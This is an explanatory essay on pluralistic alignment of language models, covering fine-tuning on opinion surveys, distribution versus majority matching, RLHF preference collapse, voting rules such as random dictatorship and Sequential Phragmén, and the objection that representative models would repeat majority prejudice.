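The left side is the share of the whole population that gives answer *y* to question *x*. The right side multiplies the share of each group that gives that answer by the group's share of the population, *w*, and adds the results. The rule doesn't work for overlapping groups such as women and Catholics, because it would count Catholic women twice. Figures for small groups are also unreliable. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on a percentage is about ten points either way.

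Surveys cover only the questions someone thought to ask. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended requests, it is unclear whether anyone has recorded how often people would give each response. For example, no poll shows how Americans would divide over the right tone for a letter to a landlord.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

The most direct way to change the model is to fine-tune it on survey results, which means continuing its training on this smaller set of examples. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on the OpinionQA questions. One question was how much priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations. Among American respondents, 53.8 percent called it a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important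 but not a top priority, 8.2 percent gave it a lower priority, and 3.9 percent opposed it.

The training reduces a quantity called cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log q(a)$$

Here *p(a)* is the share of respondents who chose answer *a*, and *q(a)* is the probability the model assigns to that answer's letter. With natural logarithms, a model that puts 97 percent on "top priority" and 1 percent on each other answer has a loss of 2.14. A model that reproduces the survey shares has a loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. If the training data had instead listed "top priority" as the one correct answer, the loss would be 0.03 for the confident model and 0.62 for the matching model. Training would then push the model toward certainty.

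Before fine-tuning, the average Wasserstein distance between Llama's answers and the public's was 0.22. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Some of this improvement came from making the model less certain. When Jo adjusted the model's confidence by the same amount on every question, without fine-tuning, the distance fell to 0.17.

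Jo also trained the model on one subject at a time and tested it on seven others. The match improved for nearly every pair of subjects, but by different amounts. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped greatly with questions about trust in institutions, and training on AI and technology companies helped greatly with questions about online dating and social media. A developer therefore can't rely on a few survey topics to correct a model's opinions on everything else.

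The fine-tuning made the model do worse on almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports from a test of general knowledge. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on the answers of 100-person panels from the game show *Family Feud*. That version improved on the knowledge test, but it cut off about one story in three and consistently left out the punchlines of its jokes.

Jo also asked the survey-trained model open questions, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no discernible difference from the original model's answers. This is weak evidence, because Jo read 100 responses per question from one very small model. But it suggests that a developer could greatly improve a model's score on survey questions without changing what users read.

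### Combining the views of several groups

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington and New York University left the main model unchanged and fine-tuned six small models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each small model comments on a question, and the main model produces a separate answer distribution for each comment. A program then averages these distributions, weighting them by, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. Suppose the three groups make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of voters, and the corresponding comments lead the main model to support a policy 80, 20 and 50 percent of the time. The combined support is 0.32 + 0.07 + 0.125, or about 52 percent.

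If a community is missing, the developer can add a small model for it without retraining the large one. The researchers report that the method improved the match by at least 10.9 percent on moral dilemmas and international survey questions. For the dilemmas, however, the target was full agreement on the clear cases and an even split on the ambiguous ones, rather than a measured opinion distribution. Jo objects that the method assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

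The six models also ignore disagreement within each community. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to include it without training on any opinion surveys. For each question and country, their method works as follows:

1. Select age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity seem relevant, then form groups from every combination.
2. Estimate the size of each group from public statistics. If 20 percent of adults are under 30 and 40 percent have degrees, young graduates get 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent, as if age and education were unrelated. A language model removes implausible groups.
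3. Have a language model write a typical persona for each group, and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. Get an answer distribution for each perspective, average these within each group, and combine the groups.

The method was tested on 2,088 questions covering 131 countries. The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It does not account for the order of the answers.

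| Distance from national opinion | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted by size | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, groups weighted equally | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

Across these questions and a separate set on health and the environment, the distance was 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower than with Modular Pluralism, but much of it remained. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.27 is roughly the gap between a population that splits 50–50 and a model that splits 80–20.

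Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. Wu and colleagues say this is partly because the method made larger errors on larger groups. If matching the population's proportions had produced the improvement, weighting by size should have done better. Including many perspectives seems to have mattered more than weighting them in proportion to group size.

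Wu and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning on survey distributions, testing both on new questions. Fine-tuning did much better with Mistral-7B, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292 for their method, but worse with the other three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, its distance was 0.539, compared with 0.394 for just naming the country. The best method therefore depends on the model, and a developer has to test the model it intends to release.

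### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Those tests use the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. A user sees only one answer, so the model has to give different answers in different conversations for opinions to reach users in the right proportions. Current assistants are bad at this. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent.

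The same thing happened when the model was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Developers can usually make output more varied by raising the *temperature*, a setting that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. On some of the tests, the top two answers were 14 points apart in raw score. To turn that gap into a 70–30 split, the temperature *T* would have to satisfy

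$$\frac{14}{T} = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85$$

which gives a temperature of about 17. The highest setting available was 2.

Jang and colleagues then tried 100 questions from OpinionQA. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas with different combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party, and collected one answer from each. The resulting distribution had a *total variation distance* of 0.46 from the public's, meaning that 46 percent of the answers would have to change to match it. When they instead asked GPT-4o once to describe the public's distribution, its estimate had an error of 0.22. The personas added little variety because each tended to repeat its answers. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed for 57 percent of persona–question pairs. Personas based on actual survey respondents did no better.

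GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Jang and colleagues found that five other families of tuned models also favour one number. They also tracked the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open model whose intermediate versions are public. The average sampling error was 0.236 for the base model and rose after each stage of tuning, to 0.442. They suggest this happens because tuning rewards a model for each answer separately, so it does best by repeating whichever answer earns the highest reward.

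*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found a milder version of this problem. When five models wrote 30 sample answers in one response, their errors were 9 to 44 percent larger than when they described the distribution. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters had a still larger error of 0.550, compared with 0.363 for giving every answer the same probability.

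Varying the answer order, question wording and persona position from call to call reduced GPT-4o's error on the OpinionQA questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Meister and colleagues mention a more thorough solution, feeding the distribution the model describes into an external random sampler. The sampler would pick an opinion at random in those proportions, and the model could then argue for it. This would make distribution matching much easier, but the assistant's opinion on abortion or gun control would come from a random-number generator.

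### Errors hidden by a good match

Even a perfect match for the whole population can hide large errors within groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size have 80 and 20 percent support, and the model swaps the two figures. The total variation distance is then 0 for the population but 0.6 within each group. Nobody would notice until the model had information about which group a user belonged to, or a researcher asked it to represent one of the groups.

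Real models make some errors of this kind. Jang and colleagues compared the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans with the difference between actual ones. With ordinary prompts, the two differences were in the same direction on 64 percent of the questions they checked. Varying the prompts raised this to 76 percent.

A model can also answer every question in the right proportions and still combine opinions in ways that people do not. Suppose the same half of a population supports both stricter gun control and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. A model that picks its opinion on each question independently will match both totals, but half the time it will support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in this population does.

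*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The first method named the group in the prompt. The second used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from members of one group. On single questions, OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the survey results than the prompted model's for eight of the ten groups.

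They then looked at which pairs of answers rose and fell together from group to group, among humans and in the model, and correlated the two patterns. A correlation of 1 would mean the patterns were the same, and 0 would mean they had no resemblance.

| | Individual questions | Broad topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One half of the survey respondents compared with the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

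The method that was better on single questions was worse at reproducing the connections between them, and both methods did so very poorly. The study covers one small model, and it measures how the averages of ten groups vary together, not how individual people combine their opinions. Still, it shows that a good score on separate questions is no evidence that a model reproduces people's outlooks. A developer could pick one simulated person at the start of each conversation and have the model keep to that person's views. This would work only if the simulated people were realistic, which Williams and colleagues give reason to doubt.

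### Simulating a population and advising a person

All of these failures are clearly defects for a pollster who tests a questionnaire on simulated respondents, or a social scientist who builds a simulated town. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure. A model that gave answers based on its own leanings instead of the population's would be no use to any of them.

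Matching is the right aim here, but current models don't achieve it reliably. An error of 0.22 means more than one answer in five would have to change to match the population, and nobody can check the size of the error for a population without survey data. Jang and colleagues advise against replacing real surveys with simulated populations where policy is at stake.

The best model for simulating people may not be the best one for helping them. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and tuned versions of the same models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that met the study's criteria. Tuned models did better on single-round games and choices between lotteries, where people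 behave more as textbook theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model towards the behaviour people approve of, which is often not how they behave. The study tested games rather than opinion surveys, but its result suggests that a developer might do better to keep separate models for simulation and assistance than to make its assistant representative.

A person who asks for advice is in a different position from the pollster. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home, and 70 percent of the reference population would say yes. A distribution-matched model has a 70 percent chance of advising her to move him. If her brother asks the same question, the chance that the two get opposite advice is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. Each sees only one recommendation, which was decided partly by chance. Voting theorists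 call the equivalent procedure random dictatorship.

The model could still give reasons for its recommendation and take the father's condition into account. But if his condition determines the right choice, the model should recommend the same thing each time. If it doesn't, the daughter needs to know that the choice is close, and she wouldn't learn that from a single confident recommendation.

Wu and colleagues mention vaccination, where attitudes differ with religion, experience and trust in institutions even when the medical evidence is clear. A health department planning a campaign would want a simulation that includes vaccine refusers in their true proportion. But a model should not tell a parent to refuse a child's vaccination because it happened to sample a refuser's opinion. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that, with matching, a harmful opinion that is common in the population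 will also be common in the model's output, and that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

Sampling is easier to defend than these examples suggest. If one assistant gave everybody the same answer, millions of people could make the same mistake, and Sorensen and colleagues cite research that links such uniformity among decision-makers to unfairness. Random variation would also keep the assistant from pushing the whole public in one direction. Friends and neighbours give conflicting advice too, and few people object, but people who ask a friend know whose opinion they are getting and can allow for it. Chatbot users do not know that another conversation might have given a different answer, and they may take the one they get as a considered judgment.

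The assistant could instead tell every user how opinion divides. The daughter and her brother would both learn that about 70 percent of people would choose the care home. Models are also much better at describing a distribution than at sampling from one. But she asked what to do, and the reasons on each side would help her more with that than the percentages, which is why Sorensen and colleagues place advice under Overton pluralism.

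## Following the majority view

A model that used majority matching would never give the brother and sister opposite advice about their father. If 70 percent of the reference population would choose the care home, it would recommend the care home every time, and it would do the same if only 51 percent would. A developer can end up with such a model unintentionally, because ordinary training pushes models toward the majority answer.

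### How training favours the majority

In RLHF, the model that predicts the annotators' choices is called a *reward model*. If 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model gives A the higher score, so the language model scores best by giving A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse".

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, which softens the effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the result for a question with two possible answers. The probability that the trained model gives answer *y* is proportional to

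$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_ref(*y*) is the probability of that answer before RLHF, *p(y)* is the share of people who prefer it, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model had no earlier preference between the answers and β is 1, the model matches the population. In practice β is much smaller, and the formula raises the shares to the 10th or 100th power:

| Split of opinion | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
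|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51–49 | 60–40 | 98–2 |
| 55–45 | 55–45 | 88–12 | 100–0 |
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 98–2 | 100–0 |

Following the majority view would do little harm if annotators disagreed only by mistake. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they often disagree because their perspectives differ, and that standard reward models still score one answer well above the other. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) offers a proof that no single reward can represent a population with diverse preferences, and argues that the model will follow the largest group. That group is a majority of the annotators, who may be quite unlike the public.

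Developers could avoid this by using a different penalty, which *On the Algorithmic Bias* proposes. It trains the model to give each answer about as often as the annotators prefer it, provided the reward model has learned their preferences correctly. Developers would need it only for questions without a single correct answer.

### Models and people on everyday dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested how closely language models agree with people as people agree less with one another. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent of two can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. The researchers had a language model retell each story so that the models being tested would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked a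 model about each dilemma once for every human judgment they had of it, about 32 times on average, and compared how often the model and the people found the behaviour acceptable.

The average gap between models and people was 25 percentage points for the best of OpenAI's models and 28 for Claude models. The models matched people well when at least 90 percent of people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points. A model that always gave the same verdict would then be 50 points off, and a 34-point gap would mean its verdicts split 84–16. Russo and colleagues say that even the best models often settled on one dominant judgment.

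AI models have been described as tending to approximate majority opinion. That description fits dilemmas on which most people agree, but when the public is evenly divided, there is no majority to follow. If a model still gives nearly everyone the same answer, that answer is a product of its training, on the questions where people are most likely to want advice.

The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6 percent of all the values in their reasons, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent.

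Prompting a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender, in the proportions found on the forum, left the gap at about 28 points. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced it to 22. The researchers also gave the model a different set of values each time, drawn from those that people mention in dilemmas on the same topic. This cut the gap to 8 points overall, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap was 11 points, compared with 24 for the pooled models. The variety of reasons seems to have mattered more than the demographic mix, though the forum is in English and its users are far from representative of the public.

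### The case for a single answer

Majority matching has some advantages over a random draw. Everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, so critics can examine it and users can discuss it with each other. Each member of the reference population has one vote. People also know the procedure from parliaments and committees, and many accept decisions they voted against because the majority chose them.

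Following the majority view pleases more people than matching the distribution of opinion. If opinion divides 60–40, the majority answer agrees with 60 percent of users. A distribution-matched model, which gives each answer as often as people hold it, agrees with a randomly chosen user only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Where the conditions of the jury theorem hold, the majority is also more likely to be right than a randomly chosen person.

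These advantages matter most when one decision has to apply to everybody. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, consider a self-driving car that is certain to hit someone and can only choose whom. The car can't present both sides. Since moral philosophers have not agreed on the right principles, Noothigattu and colleagues propose using society's combined opinion instead. A chatbot seldom faces such a choice. It answers millions of people separately and doesn't have to give them all the same opinion on abortion.

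### A vote among 1.3 million people

Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups should die. The researchers had 18,254,285 such comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They turned them into a decision procedure as follows:

1. Describe each outcome with 23 numbers. These include how many men, pregnant women, doctors or dogs would die, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
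2. Fit a *preference vector* to each voter. This is a list of 23 weights, one for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up gives the outcome a score, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that give higher scores to the outcomes the voter chose.
3. Average the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. In an emergency, score the possible outcomes with the average vector and choose the highest.

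The system averages the individual models in advance because a car has no time to consult 1.3 million of them during a crash. To find out how much averaging changes the decisions, the researchers compared it with a *Borda count*, in which each voter ranks the outcomes and gives more points to those ranked higher. They simulated the votes by sampling from the individual models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 percent when there were ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the system nearly always chose what most of the simulated voters preferred.

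The test measures what is lost by averaging the individual vectors, but not whether those vectors describe the voters accurately. Each voter made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, even 30 comparisons each led to the correct group decision only 84.3 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that much of the error will cancel out across the much larger number of real voters. They also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and would use the vote only after all technical and legal ways of deciding have failed.

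### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how much a minority gets from averaging its preferences with a majority's. Their model has two groups, with the minority making up a share α of the population. Members of a group all have the same preference vector, and the two groups' vectors have equal length but different directions.

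Subtracting the numbers that describe one outcome from those that describe another gives an arrow pointing from the first outcome to the second. A group prefers the second outcome if the arrow is within 90 degrees of the group's own vector, so two groups disagree when the arrow is within 90 degrees of one group's vector but not the other's. If arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of disagreement is the angle between the two groups' vectors divided by 180 degrees. Groups whose vectors are at right angles therefore disagree on about half of all pairs of outcomes.

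The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it leads to a different choice from the majority's, that choice is the minority's. The minority's share of the disputes is therefore the chance that the average disagrees with the majority, divided by the chance that the two groups disagree. The 180s cancel, leaving

$$\text{minority's share of disputes} = \frac{\text{angle between the majority's vector and the average}}{\text{angle between the two groups' vectors}}$$

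The direction of the average is easiest to picture as a walk. For a 30 percent minority, walk 7 km in the majority's direction, then 3 km in the minority's. A straight line from start to finish points in the average direction. If the two legs are at right angles, the line is 23.2 degrees from the first leg, and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of disputes. If the directions are 150 degrees apart, the second leg mostly undoes the first. The line is then only 18.8 degrees from the majority's direction, and the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5 percent. For any share α and any angle ω between the groups, the angle φ between the majority and the average is given by

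$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin \omega}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha \cos \omega}$$

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won at 60° | At 90° | At 120° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 34.1% | 25.5% |

A minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. If they want exactly opposite things, the minority gets nothing. The percentages are only illustrations, because real groups are not uniform and real dilemmas do not point equally in all directions. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would persist in a more realistic model. On the Moral Machine data, averaging agreed with the simulated majority in 98.2 percent of two-way dilemmas, so it very seldom gave a minority its way.

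The minority does worse if people report their preferences strategically. Suppose again that the minority is 30 percent and the groups are at right angles. The majority can exaggerate by reporting a vector 25.4 degrees further from the minority than its real one. The minority's best reply is to report a vector at right angles to the majority's real one, but this only cancels the exaggeration, and the average ends up on the majority's real vector. Neither group can then do better by changing its report, which makes this a *pure equilibrium*. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. With a 30 percent minority, one exists as long as the groups are less than about 154.6 degrees apart. At wider angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

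People can produce this result without conspiring, but they need to know how large the groups are and where the average lies. Annotators rating separate answers for a company usually know neither. A public consultation on how a model should behave, with published results and organised campaigns, would be much more vulnerable to it.

Taking a median instead of an average makes it harder for an individual to gain by lying, but it does not help the minority. With a *coordinate-wise median*, the developer takes the middle value of each weight separately. If more than half of the voters report the same weights, the result is exactly those weights, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

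### Choosing one person at random

Random dictatorship restores the minority's share. For each decision, the developer picks one person at random and follows that person's preference, so a 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of disputes on average, however far apart the groups are. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report counts only if they are picked, and then telling the truth gets them the outcome they prefer.

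Distribution matching amounts to random dictatorship, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines as a policy that gives each option a probability equal to the share of people whose favourite it is. The paper proves that this policy meets all of the paper's requirements for proportional treatment, but that no method can learn it from pairwise comparisons alone. An example with three answers shows why. In one population, half rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise vote in both populations is a tie, so the comparisons look identical. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. A developer who wants to match favourites has to ask people for them or rely on assumptions about how people choose.

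Feffer and colleagues collect several objections to random dictatorship. It leaves a lot to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked, which seems wrong for major decisions. People may also trust a colleague's judgment more than a random stranger's.

The procedure can also miss good compromises. For example, nine friends might be choosing among ten restaurants. Each has a different favourite that the other eight dislike, but all nine like the tenth restaurant almost as much as their own favourite. Letting a randomly chosen friend decide pleases only that friend, and the tenth restaurant never wins. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that this kind of loss can grow in proportion to the number of options. In head-to-head votes, the tenth restaurant would beat each of the others by eight to one.

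Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that it can satisfy a majority's weak preference while greatly harming a minority. Majority rule has the same fault, and it satisfies the majority's preference every time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using chance more sparingly. A *maximal lottery* always picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. It randomises when there is none, for instance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This deals with cases in which the majority has no consistent preference, but when people split 60–40 between two answers, the lottery still picks the more popular one every time.

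### Sharing out a series of decisions

A minority can also get its share without randomness if the same people make many decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, begin with a bloc of 51 percent of voters that always votes together and so wins every decision under majority rule. They study rules under which each group's share of the decisions roughly matches its share of the voters.

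One of these, *Sequential Phragmén*, is based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the supporters of the winning option divide among themselves. The rule picks the option that keeps the heaviest individual load as low as possible, so people who have already won many decisions have to wait. Suppose blocs of 70 and 30 people disagree about everything. Each win adds 1/70 to the load of everyone in the larger bloc, or 1/30 to that of everyone in the smaller one. The larger bloc wins the first two decisions, which brings each member's load to 2/70, or 0.029. A third win would raise this to 0.043, while a first win for the smaller bloc would give its members a load of only 0.033, so the smaller bloc wins the third decision. After ten decisions, the larger bloc has won seven and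 the smaller bloc three.

Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate preference model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds of dilemmas chosen to provoke disagreement. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. Despite this balance, the combined model made the same choice as a simple vote for the most popular option in 84 percent of rounds, and it left the least satisfied countries worse off than the proportional rules did. The experiment was small, but it suggests that recruiting a representative pool of annotators is not enough if developers then fit a single model to the pooled answers.

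Proportional rules can be used with very little loss in overall satisfaction. Chandak and colleagues also used ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people had voted on many offices and ballot measures at once. One rule, *Proportional Approval Voting*, gives less weight to each additional win for the same voter. It spread satisfaction more equally than the actual counting method did, and the average was almost as high. However, it requires everyone's votes on all the issues in advance, and no proportional rule can fully prevent people from gaining by misreporting what they want.

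These rules would be an odd way to choose a chatbot's opinions. A model might oppose euthanasia only because supporters of euthanasia had won on gun control and taxes, which would not help a patient asking about euthanasia. The rules make more sense for the written policies that govern a model's behaviour, such as those on refusing requests or discussing religion. Those policies contain many separate decisions that apply to all users, and a group that lost on one could win on another. Voters would need a way to say which decisions matter most to them, because a minority gains little from winning three decisions in ten if they are the three it cares about least.

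## The objection that representativeness ratifies majority prejudice

Distribution matching and majority matching both take a population's opinions as they are, including those that are hostile to other people. Critics object that a more representative model would repeat this hostility to its users and give it authority. Even a minority that gets its way on a fair share of decisions can still lose the one on whether its members may marry or keep their jobs.

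John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can tyrannise over people through prevailing opinion as well as through law. A chatbot can repeat prevailing opinion to millions of people. Santurkar and colleagues warned that a model that perfectly represents human opinion may also replicate human biases. Neuman adds in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that strong public support does not make a discriminatory policy just.

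### The argument and a worked example

The objection has five steps:

1. Some widely held opinions are prejudiced.
2. A representative model expresses each opinion in proportion to its support in the reference population.
3. A representative model therefore expresses prejudiced opinions, and it expresses the popular ones often.
4. Some existing models express these opinions less often than the population does.
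5. Making those models more representative would therefore make them more prejudiced.

The conclusion depends on step 4. If 10 percent of a population holds a prejudiced view and a model expresses it in 30 percent of its answers, matching the population would make the model less prejudiced. This can happen because machine-learning systems often pick up prejudice from their training data. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite a decade of research on this, including language software that absorbed gender stereotypes. Current chatbots, however, mostly lean toward tolerance. In The Economist's comparison, 24 of 25 models fell in the half of the cultural map associated with more accepting views of homosexuality, so step 4 probably holds for that subject in many countries.

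Suppose that 70 percent of a population would deny a minority some right, and that a skewed model would deny it in 20 percent of its answers. With only two possible answers, the OpinionQA score is 1 minus the gap between the two shares, so this model scores 1 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. Other models would score as follows:

| Model | Answers that deny the right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never denies the right | 0% | 0.3 |
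| The skewed model | 20% | 0.5 |
| After distribution matching | 70% | 1.0 |
| After majority matching | 100% | 0.7 |

In a million conversations about the right, distribution matching would raise the number of hostile answers from 200,000 to 700,000 and earn a perfect score. Majority matching would make all million answers hostile and still score better than the model the developer started with. A model that never denied the right would score worst. The score does not depend on a question's subject, so a gap in opinion on equal rights counts the same as a gap in opinion on car-free streets.

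The argument applies only to opinions a model presents as its own or acts on. A campaigner who wants to know how much opposition she faces still needs to be able to learn from a model that 70 percent of the country is against her.

### Majority prejudice in surveys

Survey figures support step 1. The Arab Barometer, a survey of the Middle East and North Africa, found in 2018–19 that between 5 and 26 percent of people accepted homosexuality, depending on the country. On a yes-or-no question in the least accepting country, a matched model would express acceptance in one conversation out of twenty. A model that always expressed acceptance would score 0.05, and one that never did would score 0.95.

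Kazeev and Phan cite other surveys in which majorities across much of sub-Saharan Africa and parts of Eurasia reject homosexuality. They put the number of adults who hold this view at well over two billion. They seem to have added up the populations of those countries, which would include people who disagree with the majority. The actual number is therefore smaller, though still very large.

Whether it does more harm to match the distribution of opinion or to follow the majority can depend on the reference population. According to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan quote, about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority does. A model matched to the distribution of world opinion would defend physical punishment in about three conversations out of ten, while a model that followed the world majority never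 would. In a country where 60 percent hold this belief, following the majority would be worse, because the model would defend physical punishment every time rather than in six conversations out of ten.

Some of Kazeev and Phan's other evidence is weaker. They report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but those respondents are describing how hiring works, and many of them may hate it. The answers on bribery are more relevant. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said an official is never justified in accepting a bribe. Kazeev and Phan regard this attitude as a sensible adaptation to corrupt institutions, but they argue that a model that shared it would help people work within those institutions and so help preserve them.

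Surveys may also misreport prejudice. Santurkar and colleagues note that the panel behind OpinionQA has had problems with *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give interviewers answers that make a good impression. Some people probably hide their tolerance of homosexuality where it is a crime, and some probably hide their hostility to it in liberal cities. A model matched to survey answers would reproduce what people are willing to tell an interviewer.

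Kazeev and Phan conclude that advocates of pluralism address whose preferences a model should represent for the sake of fairness, but not the separate moral question of whether those preferences are worth perpetuating. They write that a model that learns every group's typical view of gender roles, religious tolerance and outsiders does not get rid of bias but "gives bias a menu", on which each group finds its own prejudices. They see no neutral option, because a developer must either go along with such norms where they are dominant or overrule them.

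The objection is a little unfair to the pluralists, because Sorensen and colleagues already allow developers to exclude hateful or unreasonable answers, as Kazeev and Phan acknowledge. The two sides disagree mostly about priority. Kazeev and Phan would first require accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only within those limits.

### Minorities as holders and targets of opinions

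Representing a minority can mean including its members' opinions or protecting its members from other people's opinions. Matching only includes their opinions. Suppose the minority in the worked example makes up 5 percent of the population and all its members support their own right. The 70 percent of the population who would deny that right then all belong to the other 95 percent. In a survey that left out the minority, 70/95, or about 74 percent, of respondents would oppose the right. Including the minority in proportion to its size lowers that share to 70 percent.

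Having their views represented may be most of what the elderly or the devout want. It helps a small group much less if other people want to exclude that group, and it does nothing for people whom surveys do not reach. Children are the clearest case of people surveys miss. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that around 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, but surveys of adults do not include children's opinions.

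Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, make a related criticism of how researchers evaluate models. An answer acceptable to most people can systematically fail a minority, and an average score will hide the failure. They would identify the *legitimate stakeholders* in a decision partly by whose welfare or rights it materially affects. On that definition, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has a claim to attention on questions about its own rights because it has the most to lose, regardless of its size.

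A developer could give more weight to the views of the people an opinion is about. This usually helps, but members of a group sometimes share the prejudice against it. Neuman points out that people's preferences may have adapted to oppressive conditions. A woman who has heard since childhood that a husband is allowed to hit his wife might tell an interviewer the same thing.

### Limiting matching to reasonable disagreement

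Most defenders of representativeness would reply that they want a model to match a population only on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as how many streets should be free of cars, and not on prejudices. In the worked example, they would discard the answer given by the 70 percent, so the model would always support the right and would score 0.3. This result seems correct to anyone who thinks the minority has the right, but the model would no longer be representative on that question.

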